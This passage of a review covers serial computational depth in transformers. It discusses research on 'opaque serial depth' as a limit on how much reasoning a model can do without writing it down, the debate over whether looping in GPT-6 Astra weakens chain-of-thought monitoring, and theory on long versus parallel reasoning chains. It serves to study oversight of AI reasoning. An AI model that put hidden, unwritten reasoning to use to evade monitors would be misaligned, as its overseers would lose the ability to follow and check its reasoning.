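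Most of these results require the right answer on every input, while users often care about typical ones. For shuffles of five cups this makes little difference, because any series can be converted into a random one. One can insert a random shuffle and its inverse between each pair of neighbouring shuffles, add one more random shuffle at the end, and merge each original shuffle with the random ones next to it. The merged series is completely random, but undoing the last random shuffle gives the answer to the original series. A model that got 95% of random series right could therefore solve any series almost certainly, by trying several randomized versions and taking the most common answer.

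## The serial depth of current models

The theorems about transformers apply to inputs that grow without limit. They don't show how many sequential steps an existing model can carry out before it writes a token, so researchers have begun to count them.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) introduced opaque serial depth, a measure intended to help determine how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. It is the depth of the computation between one readable result and the next. Written tokens count as readable, but the vectors inside the model don't. The count starts again at each token, so an ordinary language model's opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass, even if it writes 10,000 tokens before answering.

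### Counting gates

The method treats a forward pass as a circuit whose wires carry numbers instead of bits. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. All the numbers have the same fixed precision. Since a gate has at most two inputs, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* layers of gates, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The output unit only multiplies and adds.

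| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | Replacing negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

The network does 47 operations in total. With 1,000 units in each hidden layer, it would do about two million, but its depth would rise only to 25.

The definition also limits the number of gates to a fixed power of the number of weights, which rules out replacing the network with a table of all possible inputs.

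### The Gemma 3 models

Gemma 3 is a family of language models whose weights Google has published. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for four of them. The smallest of the four, Gemma 3 1B, has about a billion weights, in 26 layers, and uses vectors of 1,152 entries. Adding up 1,152 numbers takes 11 layers of gates. In 22 of the model's layers, each position attends only to the most recent 512 tokens. The longest path through one of these layers has 169 gates:

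| Operation | Gates on the longest path |
|---|---|
| Attention | 71 |
| Feedforward network | 28 |
| Normalisation, four times | 68 |
| Adding the results to the vector, twice | 2 |

Normalising a vector takes 17 steps, of which one squares all the entries, 11 add the squares and five rescale the vector.

The other four layers attend to the whole text, which can have up to 32,768 tokens. At that length, two of the sums in attention take 15 steps each instead of nine, so the path through each of these layers has 181 gates. Together, the 26 layers contribute 4,442 gates. Looking up a token's vector at the start and computing the scores for the next token at the end add 48, for a total of 4,490.

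| Model | Layers | Entries per vector | Depth, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 |

Gemma 3 27B has about 27 times as many weights as Gemma 3 1B, but the bound on its serial depth is only 2.6 times as high. The length of the text matters even less. For Gemma 3 1B, lengthening the text from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens adds 40 steps to the bound.

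Most of these steps are parts of long sums, not steps of reasoning. In the chain of look-ups from the previous section, each look-up took one layer. By that method, a model with 26 layers can do about 26 dependent look-ups in one pass, although its longest path has thousands of gates.

### Why the figures are upper bounds

By this definition, a model's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of permitted size that computes the same outputs. Nobody knows a practical way to find that circuit, but the depth of any circuit of permitted size that computes those outputs is an upper bound on the model's depth.

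Suppose a network multiplies six numbers by weights, adds the products and then adds a constant. In that order, this takes 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 layers of gates. But the constant can join the sum as a seventh term, and adding seven numbers also takes three layers, so four layers are enough in total.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates an upper bound from a model's code in a few seconds. It often misses savings of this kind, and its bound for Gemma 3 1B is 5,728, 28% higher than the 4,490 counted by hand. The hand count may miss savings too, and the known methods for proving lower bounds on depth are too weak to show how far below 4,490 the true depth might be.

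The program also gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative feedforward networks and each token uses only a few of them. It gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. The comparison is only rough evidence, because the mixture-of-experts model also has 28 layers instead of 48, uses narrower vectors and processes a much shorter text. The difference in layers accounts for a factor of 1.7 in the 2.75-fold difference in depth.

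Other designs can have much greater serial depth. If a model with the depth of Gemma 3 1B fed its final vector back into its first layer 1,000 times without writing a token, the bound on its serial depth would be about 4.5 million. A recurrent network, which passes a hidden vector from each token to the next, can have a chain as long as its text. If a model keeps vectors in memory from one conversation to the next, the chain has no fixed limit.

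Diffusion models are harder to classify. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the text after each revision as readable, so they count only one pass. They acknowledge that this text can show a model changing its answer from 8 to 7 without showing why.

### Depth across open models

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a version of the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. In their version, a gate can compute any function that takes two 32-bit numbers and returns one, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates.

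They also define more precisely which results are readable. The model must have learned the meanings of its tokens from human-made material, such as text or code, and must not have been trained to use them to encode something else. The tokens still count as readable even if ordinary training later makes the written reasoning hard to follow. Developers can therefore work out a model's depth before they train it, but a low depth doesn't guarantee that people can follow its reasoning.

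The two counts for Gemma 3 1B differ by more than a factor of two:

| | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 22 layers that read 512 tokens | 169 | 73 |
| Each of the 4 layers that read the whole text | 181 | 79 |
| Steps outside the layers | 48 | 32 |
| Total | 4,490 | 1,954 |

Much of the difference comes from normalisation, which Sheffield and colleagues mostly calculate alongside other operations. Their gates can also do more. Gemma's vectors use 16-bit numbers, so two fit into one 32-bit input, and a single gate can add four. A gate can multiply its inputs by fixed weights and add the products in the same step.

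A serial depth figure means little unless the counting method is given. For models whose design is secret, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both counted the same way.

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* entries and a text of *S* tokens, they give the approximate depth

*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. With 100 layers, vectors of 8,000 entries and a million tokens, this comes to 8,900. Doubling the size of the vectors adds only 400 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

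Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly across open models, roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters (the weights a model uses for each token). On this trend, doubling the depth takes about 16 times as many active parameters. No open model that reasons in written text had a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

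They also estimated how fast depth will grow. Frontier developers have increased the computing power used for training about fivefold each year, and a well-known rule for efficient training suggests that active parameters should grow as the square root of that computing power. Depth would then grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. The estimate assumes that developers keep the current design, and Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that depth should grow somewhat faster for the best performance.

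Two open models have much more serial depth per layer than the others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs an iterative normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, and each run adds 100 steps to the path, for a total of 12,200. But each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can hardly contribute to reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard counting these steps as a flaw in their measure. Gates with 256-bit inputs could do a whole run in one step.

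The other model, Kimi-K3, carries information along the text in a hidden state that it updates at every token. If the updates run one after another, the chain grows with the length of the text. But each update multiplies the state and adds something to it, as in the savings account example from the section on shortcuts, so a circuit can combine many updates in a few rounds. Kimi-K3 is therefore only moderately deeper than an ordinary transformer of its size. Sheffield and colleagues consider this increase in depth somewhat more meaningful than DeepSeek's.

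### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that part of the model uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Kahn (2026) explained in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that looping can save computing power but leaves some of a model's reasoning unwritten. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

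Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph of its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn reported that Pachocki and several colleagues also said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This suggests that Astra loops to some extent.

Looping doesn't necessarily make a model deeper than others. A block of 60 layers used twice has the same depth as 120 separate layers. Pachocki's statement therefore addresses the right quantity, but it leaves much open:

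- OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so the statement gives a ratio to an unknown number.
- GPT-4 is an old model, and OpenAI's later models may have been shallower. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.
- Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind Redwood's measure, pointed out that the number of loops might work like a dial, set low for now but easy to turn up.

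Greenblatt's last point depends on whether more loops would improve the model much. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. The deepest looped transformer it describes, Huginn, was trained with up to 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards. The post also quotes a language model's summary of the research, which the post's author had mostly not checked against the papers. According to this summary, larger looped models have used fewer loops, such as two in a model with 20 billion parameters. This suggests that many loops may not be worth the extra computation, but it is weak evidence about a model of Astra's size.

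People also disagree about how much depth would be worrying. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if no chain of computation outside the text exceeds 100,000 serial operations. Roger estimated that GPT-3 uses about 400 serial operations in a forward pass, so it could have looped through 250 passes and stayed within the limit. Geoffrey Irving, who had been asking experts in circuit complexity about such arguments, objected that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low.

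The known lower bounds are weak, which supports Irving's objection. No known method can prove that a particular problem in P needs hundreds of layers of ordinary gates at any realistic size, so no one can currently prove that a depth of several thousand rules out any particular piece of reasoning. That depth limit may still make long reasoning hard in practice, but only experiments can show how hard.

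Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more about Astra's design later. On 9 September, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still described the claims about the design as rumours. Sheffield and colleagues, also writing after the release, could cite only press reports and Pachocki's statement on Astra's depth. They note that Astra's written reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models, which would fit a deeper model. But Pachocki had said that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons unrelated to architectural changes, and Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear.

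### Tasks of different lengths

One way to measure reasoning without written steps is to find the longest task a model can complete without them, measured by the time a person would need. According to the LessWrong post, whose author worked on a 2026 study of this kind, the study's experiments suggest that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to handle tasks twice as long.

If this also held for looping, doubling a model's depth would let it handle tasks about six times as long, so "within a factor of two" would allow a large change in what the model can do. But the post warns that the experiments on open models had several confounders and that its author is not very confident in the figure. Models with more layers are usually larger in other ways. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the model with the most layers also has the widest vectors and the most weights, so comparing these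 models would not show which of the three matters.

The post's author also expects looping to help less than extra layers. A new layer adds weights that can store more knowledge or learn a different operation, while a loop can only reuse the weights the model already has.

### Deduction without written steps

A more closely controlled experiment can show whether a model fails because it has too few layers or for some other reason. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small transformers on deduction from facts and rules, a problem that an earlier section showed to be P-complete. Each rule had one to three conditions, and the model had to decide whether a given statement followed.

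They measured the difficulty of a problem by the number of rounds it takes when each round applies every rule whose conditions hold. Suppose the facts are A and B, and the rules are "if A and B, then C" and "if C, then D". Then C appears in the first round and D in the second. If the statement to be proved doesn't follow from the facts and rules, the difficulty is the number of rounds until nothing new appears.

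In the main comparison, the models had eight layers and vectors of 256 entries. They trained on problems with at most 30 statements and six rounds. The tests went up to 60 statements and 12 rounds, and used problems structured differently from the training problems.

A model can often guess the answer to a randomly generated problem without any deduction. In the original training data, for example, the answer was more likely to be yes if the statement in question appeared in many rules (a correlation of 0.43). Vompa and Tammet therefore added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which reduced the correlation to 0.08.

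They also changed how the models learned in two ways. In one, a model practised both answering directly and writing out its deductions, but could not read the written deductions when answering directly. In the other, each position could read the whole problem instead of only the part before it. They trained models with and without each change, in all combinations, and calculated how much each change added, on average, to the accuracy of direct answers. The figures in the table are in percentage points. The gain from paired problems is for models that also practised written deductions.

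| Change | 30 statements, up to 6 rounds | 30 statements, 7 to 12 rounds | 60 statements, up to 6 rounds | 60 statements, 7 to 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practising written deductions as well | 18.9 | 5.3 | 15.4 | 0.6 |
| Reading the whole problem | 8.4 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| Adding paired problems | 7.1 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 |

Some of these averages are uncertain. For example, the 8.4-point gain from reading the whole problem has a margin of error of 7.1 points. But for problems within six rounds, the pattern suggests that many failures had little to do with depth. Models with the same eight layers answered considerably more problems correctly when they had better training data and had practised writing out deductions, even though they wrote out no deductions during these tests.

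The theory probably also explains why reading the whole problem helps. A model that can attend only to earlier text can't use a later rule when it processes an earlier one. The same kind of missing information prevents pointer doubling in the look-up problem of Chen and colleagues. Written steps come after the whole problem, so the model can use every rule in any order when it writes them.

Vompa and Tammet also found that adding layers brought the accuracy of direct answers closer to that of written deductions, as long as each position could read the whole problem. With enough layers, the two methods were nearly equally accurate on larger problems and on problems with a different structure. This doesn't conflict with the P-completeness of deduction, because problems with at most 60 statements and a few rounds need only a modest number of layers.

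The models still had to write out their deductions to solve problems that took more rounds than any in training. Limited depth could be the cause, since a model that does one round per layer can't do 12 rounds in eight layers. But the models had also never seen a problem with more than six rounds, so they may have learned a procedure that stops at six even when more layers are available. A model that writes its deductions is less affected by both difficulties, because each written step is the same small operation and the model can repeat it as often as the problem requires.

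## One long chain of thought against many short ones

A model that writes out its reasoning can use extra computing power to write one longer chain of thought, or to write many separate chains whose answers a program then combines. Separate chains finish sooner because many copies of the model can write them at the same time. They also require less computation per token. One chain of 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million comparisons per attention operation, while ten chains of 1,000 tokens take about 5 million in total.

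A program that runs many short chains can combine their answers by majority vote. If it can check answers, it can instead look for one that passes, a method called best-of-*n*. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a task on which both methods are very poor substitutes for one long chain.

### Which target is connected?

The model receives a list of two-way links between numbered places, a starting place and two targets. The links form two separate networks of the same shape. One target is in the same network as the start, and the model has to identify it. The numbers and the order of the list are random, so they can't be used to find the answer. A chain that follows the links from the start to a target proves the answer, and a program can check it.

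The first theorem compares one chain of length polynomial in *n*, the number of places, with polynomially many chains of constant length. The long chain can always succeed because it can run an ordinary search. A majority vote over the short chains does essentially no better than chance on some networks, if TC0 does not contain L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory.

The proof treats the whole vote as one circuit. A forward pass of a model with a fixed number of layers is a majority circuit of constant depth. Generating five tokens chains five such circuits together, and the vote adds one more majority gate. A fixed list of bits that works for every input can replace the random choices of tokens, so the vote is a TC0 circuit. Deciding whether two places are connected is complete for L, so a vote that always solved the task would put all of L in TC0.

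The last step turns the two-target puzzle into a test of whether A is connected to B. The circuit makes a second copy of the network, picks one of the two copies at random, and uses the vote to decide which copy of B is connected to the A in that copy. If A and B are connected, the vote always matches the circuit's pick. If they are not, the two copies of B are indistinguishable, so the vote matches half the time. Over 20 repetitions, each with new random numbering, an unconnected pair has about a one in a million chance of matching every time.

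This theorem covers only chains that stay the same length as the network grows. For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues used the vertex query model, a simplified model of a chain of thought. The reasoner can only ask for the neighbours of one place at a time and cannot see the list of links. The number of questions represents the length of the chain.

In the second theorem, each network is a single path of *L* places, with the start and the targets at the ends. A reasoner that asks about one place after another finds the answer in *L* − 1 questions. With (*L* − 2)/2 questions or fewer, the reasoner is right exactly half the time.

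Suppose each path has 100 places, numbered 1 to 100 from the end where the start is. There are 99 gaps between neighbouring positions, and a question about one place reveals links across at most two of them. So 49 questions cover at most 98 gaps, leaving at least one untouched on both paths. At that gap, the two paths are equally likely to run straight on or swap over. Swapping them changes the answer, so even a reasoner who knew every other link could only guess. Voting doesn't help if the reasoners treat the numbers as arbitrary names, because each vote is then no better than a coin toss.

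If a chain is too short to reach the target, the reasoner is unlikely to know the answer, but the third theorem shows that short chains can fail even when they are long enough to reach it. The theorem uses "bridge" networks, which are rows of intersections, each joined to the next by a short road and a road twice as long. The reasoner can ask only about the start and places it has already found, so it cannot tell the two roads apart until it has travelled the length of the short one.

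With 100 intersections and short roads of 10 links, the shortest route has 1,000 links. A reasoner with 1,200 questions can try at most 20 long roads. If it picks the short road half the time, it succeeds about once in 1.8 billion attempts. With 2,500 questions, a simple search that tries each road for 10 links fails less than once in 200,000 attempts. In general, if the number of questions is a fixed fraction below 1.5 times the length of the shortest route, the number of votes needed grows exponentially with the number of intersections.

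### Experiments on bridge networks

Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on networks of this kind, with one to five intersections. Each intersection had a short road of three links, a long road of five and a dead end of three. Some models learned to write only the shortest route, some a route that might include long roads, and others a list of every place visited in a depth-first search, which follows one road as far as it goes and then returns to try another. All of them trained on the same number of tokens.

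On networks with five intersections, known as Bridge(5), the models produced these shares of valid routes:

| What the model learned to write | Valid routes | Chance of such a route by random turns |
|---|---|---|
| The shortest route | 0.0% | 1 in 768 (0.13%) |
| Any direct route | 11.16% | 1 in 24 (4.2%) |
| The whole search | 100% | – |

The last column assumes that a reasoner picks an untried road at random at every intersection. It has three choices at the start and four at each later intersection, because the road it did not take from the previous intersection also ends there. The chance of picking the short road every time is 1/3 × (1/4)⁴, or 1/768. The accuracy of the shortest-route models fell with each extra intersection, matching this formula. They could not look three links ahead to tell the roads apart, and once they took a wrong turn, nothing in their training showed them how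 to go back.

Running more independent chains makes up for this only slowly. The chance that at least one of *n* chains finds the shortest route is 1 − (767/768)^*n*, which reaches 90% at about 1,770 chains. Reaching 90% this way requires a checker that can pick out the valid chain. If the program has to take a majority vote instead and the failed chains guess, each vote is right with probability 1/2 + 1/1,536, and it takes nearly a million votes for the majority to be right 90% of the time. Best-of-*n* also improved faster than voting in the experiments.

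Written steps could also make up for missing layers. Models with only two layers failed on the larger networks when they listed each new place once, but succeeded when they also wrote down every step back.

The experiments with larger models give weaker evidence. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested three open models with 32 billion weights on networks with two intersections. They cut off the chains at various lengths and took votes among up to 64 of them. Accuracy rose above chance only after about 1,000 tokens, and voting helped only beyond that length. In the paper's example prompt, however, the start and target are just four links apart. The models spent many of those tokens describing their general approach before they followed any links, so the threshold partly reflects how wordy they are.

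Reinforcement learning lengthened the chains, although the model was never instructed to write longer ones. The researchers took a model that had learned to write direct routes, collected its chains on networks with three intersections, and trained it further on the ones that passed the check. After four rounds, the share of valid routes rose from 21.16% to 92.02%. The original model occasionally went back after a wrong turn, although its training data contained no examples of this. Training on its own valid chains made such detours common.

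### Independent and communicating reasoners

Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that their query model has no direct theoretical backing. A transformer sees the whole list of links in every forward pass and may follow several of them before it writes a token. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proved that about log *k* layers are necessary and sufficient for an efficient transformer to follow *k* links in a related task. A model that can look ahead as far as the next branch point doesn't have to guess which path to take, so the exponential penalty applies only when the paths are longer than the model can look ahead.

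The task isn't inherently sequential, since repeated matrix squaring finds which places are connected in a few parallel rounds. The short chains fail because the reasoners are shallow and share no information. A dead end found by one chain could help the others, but independent chains can't use it and may all take the same wrong turn.

Suppose instead that a few reasoners explore Bridge(5) together. Three of them start, one on each road, and each follows three links. Only the one on the short road reaches a new intersection. It writes down that intersection's number, and four new reasoners start from there. After five stages, one of them reaches the target.

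| Method | Reasoners | Steps in total | Longest chain of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search that lists every new place | 1 | At most 50 | At most 50 |
| Independent short chains, 90% chance of a valid route | 1,770 | 26,550 | 15 |
| Explorers who report at each intersection | 19 | 57 | 15 |

Each explorer takes at most three steps, and together they do about as much work as the single search. These figures exclude the time spent writing and reading the notes.

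For two paths of 1,000 places each, one reasoner needs up to 999 questions. A group with one reasoner for each of the 2,000 places needs ten rounds, using pointer doubling in both directions. The result that 499 questions are worthless holds for each reasoner working alone, but not for the group.

Communication between models saves time on some tasks but not others. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) analysed groups of language models that each hold part of a text and exchange short messages. They proved that a single model can do the same job in about the same total number of steps, so a group can save time but not work. To find whether a million bits contain an odd number of 1s, 1,000 models need about 1,000 steps to read their shares and ten more to combine the results. But when the models have to follow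 a chain of *k* facts, such as the boss of a friend of a colleague, the task is a form of pointer chasing, and the method in the paper takes about *k* steps and *k* messages however many models share the facts.

A group of models can reduce depth only if the number of messages grows with the problem. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show that if a group can do a task with a constant total number of messages, however long the text is and however many models share it, then a single model can do the task in a constant number of steps.

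### Reasoners in relay

Reasoners who can work only briefly can also take turns. On the two paths, the first reasoner asks ten questions, writes down the last two places it reached and stops. The second reads the note and asks ten more. The 100th reasoner reaches the target, although none asks more than ten questions.

These 100 reasoners form one long chain. In measuring depth, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues count a message from one model to another as a step, just like a token a model writes for itself. By this measure, the relay is as deep as a single reasoner who asks 999 questions, and it takes at least as long. The lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought are therefore bounds on elapsed time. They don't rule out solving a problem with reasoners who each think only briefly, as long as the notes can carry everything the next reasoner needs.

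How long the notes must be depends on the task. On the two paths, two place numbers are enough. In a bridge network, a depth-first search has to remember which roads it has not tried, and in a large network it may have to remember nearly every place it has visited. The notes can be shorter if the relay takes longer. If each reasoner wanders at random and writes down only where it stopped, the relay needs about 540 steps on average to reach the target in Bridge(5), compared with at most 50 for the search that keeps a list. Omer Reingold proved in the 2000s that connectivity with two-way links is in L, so a few place numbers are enough even without random choices.

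Deduction with two-condition rules probably needs much longer notes. It is P-complete, so if notes proportional to log *n* were enough for it, every problem in P could be solved with that little memory. In the obvious relay, the notes list every statement derived so far, so they grow with the problem.

Long notes also use up the reasoners' time. Suppose a model can handle 1,000 tokens per turn, and each turn begins with 300 tokens of notes and ends with a new version of the same length. The model then writes 700 tokens per turn, but only 400 of them make progress on the problem, so the relay takes 1.75 times as long as one uninterrupted chain. With 500-token notes, it would make no progress. A later section describes experiments that test how well notes work in practice by having people take short turns at one problem.

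### Computing in rounds with small memories

In a relay, only one reasoner works at a time. A more general model has many machines, each with a small memory, working in rounds. In each round, every machine computes with what it holds and sends notes to others, but none may send or receive more than *s* words. Computer scientists developed the model to study data centres where each server holds only a small part of the data.

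In 2018, Tim Roughgarden, Sergei Vassilvitskii and Joshua Wang studied a version that mainly restricts how much each machine can receive in a round and allows unlimited computation within the round. If each machine can receive at most *s* words per round, its state depends on at most *s* words of the input after one round and at most *s*² after two. An answer that depends on all *n* words therefore takes at least log *n* / log *s* rounds, even with unlimited machines. For a million words, the minimum is two rounds if each machine can receive 1,000 words and six if it can receive ten.

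They also showed why much better bounds are hard to prove when the number of machines is polynomial. Suppose a circuit of two-input gates has 60 layers, and each machine can receive 1,024 bits. A gate's output depends on at most 1,024 values from ten layers below, so one machine can compute it in a single round, and the whole circuit takes six rounds. If *s* is a fixed power of *n*, the same method solves every problem in NC1 in a constant number of rounds. Proving that some problem in P needs a growing number of rounds would therefore prove that NC1 is smaller than P.

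Researchers rely instead on a conjecture about a simple problem, in which machines must determine whether a network of *n* places is one ring or two separate rings of half the size. Pointer doubling takes about log *n* rounds. The one-cycle-or-two conjecture is that no method with polynomially many machines can improve on this by more than a constant factor if each machine's memory is at most *n*ᶜ words, for a fixed *c* below 1. For a million places and memories of 1,000 words, doubling takes about 20 rounds, but researchers have proved only that at least two are needed.

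A machine that could hold the whole network would need one round, so this limit comes from the machines' limited memory. Proving the conjecture would also show that NC1 is smaller than L, because one worker with logarithmic memory can solve the problem by walking around a ring and counting.

Sanford and colleagues showed that a transformer layer does roughly the job of one such round, with each position in the text acting as a machine. A transformer with *R* + 1 layers can carry out any method that takes *R* rounds, although its vectors may need about *s*⁴ entries. Conversely, about *L* rounds can simulate *L* layers. If the conjecture is true, transformers with vectors much shorter than the text need about log *n* layers to tell one ring from two. About log *D* layers are enough to find all the connections in a network whose connected places are at most *D* links apart.

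A forward pass is therefore already a kind of parallel reasoning, in which token positions exchange information through attention. The short chains in the bridge experiments had only four layers for this exchange and shared no information with each other.

The model counts rounds but not the computation within them, so it measures only the delay that comes from splitting up information, not how long a machine works. One machine could do a million repeated squarings in a single round, since the chain needs very little memory. Reasoners who can work only briefly also have to divide long calculations into turns, as in the relay.

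### Equal numbers of tokens

Tests on mathematics problems give mixed results. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to write chains of a requested length, then compared longer chains with majority votes over several shorter ones, using the same total number of tokens. Voting was almost always less accurate than the longer chain, although it improved accuracy over a single shorter chain, in some cases by more than 10%. The comparison covered only one family of small models and requested lengths of up to 3,600 tokens.

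*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for three larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Majority voting over independent attempts beat a series of attempts in which the model could see its earlier work.

The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Aggarwal and Welleck varied the length of a single attempt, while the 2026 study gave the model complete attempts and asked whether a second should build on the first. If the first attempt was long enough to solve the problem, a model that reads it may gain little depth and may repeat its mistakes. One version of the serial method shows the model only its most recent attempt. This resembles a relay, except that each turn passes on a finished answer instead of partial work.

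The number of possible answers also matters. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so if 10% of the attempts are right and the wrong answers are scattered, the right answer can still win the vote. With only two possible targets, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, and a right answer with 10% of the votes loses.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also expect the best mix of chain length and number of chains to depend on the problem. They suggest that once a chain is long enough, adding more chains improves results more efficiently than lengthening it. They did not see this in their own small models, where longer chains gave better results at every total token count they tried.

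### Threads that exchange messages

The usual way to divide reasoning is fork-join, in which one copy of a model starts several others, waits for them all to finish and reads their results. *Parason* (2026) distinguishes branches that do different parts of a job from branches that test competing ideas, and argues that most earlier systems concentrated on the first kind. The independent chains on bridge networks are of the second kind. A failure in one branch would be useful to the others, but under fork-join no branch can learn of it until all have finished.

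In *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) let the copies, which they call threads, send messages to one another while they work. A thread can also start new threads, wait for a message or stop. They trained a model with 0.6 billion weights to do this, using examples produced by a program, and tested it on Sudoku.

Each cell of the puzzle gets its own thread, which tracks the numbers still possible there. When only one number is left, the thread sends it to the threads in the same row, column and box, and stops. A 9-by-9 puzzle has 81 threads, and each sends its result to 20 others. All the test puzzles could be solved this way without guessing.

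| Puzzle | Message passing | Fork-join | One chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 100%, 2 seconds | 100%, 3 seconds | 99%, 5 seconds |
| 9 × 9 | 100%, 15 seconds | 93%, 60 seconds | Too long to train |
| 16 × 16 | 92%, 118 seconds | Too long to train | Too long to train |
| 25 × 25 | 72%, 1,017 seconds | Too long to train | Too long to train |

GPT-5 Pro, tested without tools, solved 4 of 20 puzzles of the largest size. Liu and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison with their small model, because they trained that model on exactly this procedure.

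The longest chain of tokens in which each depends on the one before grew roughly as the number of cells to the power 1.2 for message passing, and to the power 1.8 for the other two methods. Going from 81 cells to 625 makes the chain about 12 times as long with message passing and about 40 times as long with the other two methods. Some growth is expected, since filling one cell may determine another, which determines a third, as in deduction from rules.

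Much of the saving comes from threads having less to read. In fork-join, one thread has to collect every result and write new instructions for all the workers, so what it reads grows with their number. With direct messages, each thread reads only what its neighbours send, which in a 25-by-25 Sudoku is at most 64 results instead of 625. A thread can also replace itself with a new one that starts from a short summary, which made the Sudoku solver more efficient.

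In a second test, threads tried different values for the variables of a logical formula with 8 to 20 variables. The first thread to find a solution reported it, and the others stopped. Fork-join has to wait for the slowest branch, so messages helped most when one branch took much longer than another. A single chain ran out of room beyond 12 variables.

The gains were smaller in a less orderly task, answering 503 questions about long texts. Each thread read one part of a text and then answered follow-up questions from a coordinating thread. Liu and colleagues compared this with a fork-join system whose workers do not retain what they have read after they report. They used two existing models without further training. The weaker model answered 37.8% of the questions correctly in 61 seconds with messages, and 29.7% in 106 seconds with fork-join. The stronger model was about equally accurate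 with messages (46.5%) and fork-join (46.7%), but took less than half the time with messages.

These averages hide large differences. On questions about collections of code, the stronger model got 28% right with messages and 52% with fork-join. With messages, each thread has to work out which other threads to ask and when. In Sudoku the rules determine this, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models may need careful instructions or more training for open-ended tasks.

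## Whether the formal limits apply to intellectual work

Sudoku and road networks have fixed rules, so anyone can count how many steps must be done one after another. This is much harder for scientific research, engineering or law, but the claim that a large group can't replace one reasoner who thinks faster or longer is mostly about such work.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could far exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the tasks they can do.

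Bostrom thought that speed helps most with long series of steps that must come in order, and that numbers help most with tasks that people can split up and work on in parallel. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on his book, summarises this as a difference in "direct reach". Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others.

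According to the notes, a group needs a task it can divide, loses time to communication, and cannot produce any single result as quickly as a comparable fast system. A speed superintelligence should therefore be able to do anything a comparable collective one can. It could make up for lacking a group's variety of knowledge by trying different approaches at different times.

In *Know Your Limits*, a 2013 review of the book by Greenlaw and colleagues, Markov uses the same reasoning against engineers who claim that *k* processors made a program more than *k* times as fast. One processor can do the work of all *k* by switching between their tasks, which takes *k* times as long, so a larger speed-up only shows that the original program was poor. Similarly, a reasoner 1,000 times as fast as a person can do the work of 1,000 people in the same time, if it can remember everything they know. Whether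 1,000 people can match the fast reasoner depends on the depth of the work.

### The argument

The argument that numbers cannot replace long or fast thinking has four premises:

1. Some problems have no fast method with a feasible number of workers.
2. Important intellectual problems contain large instances of them.
3. These instances need exact solutions, and approximation, stored results or insight can't get around them.
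4. The depth they need is more than many limited reasoners can reach in the time available.

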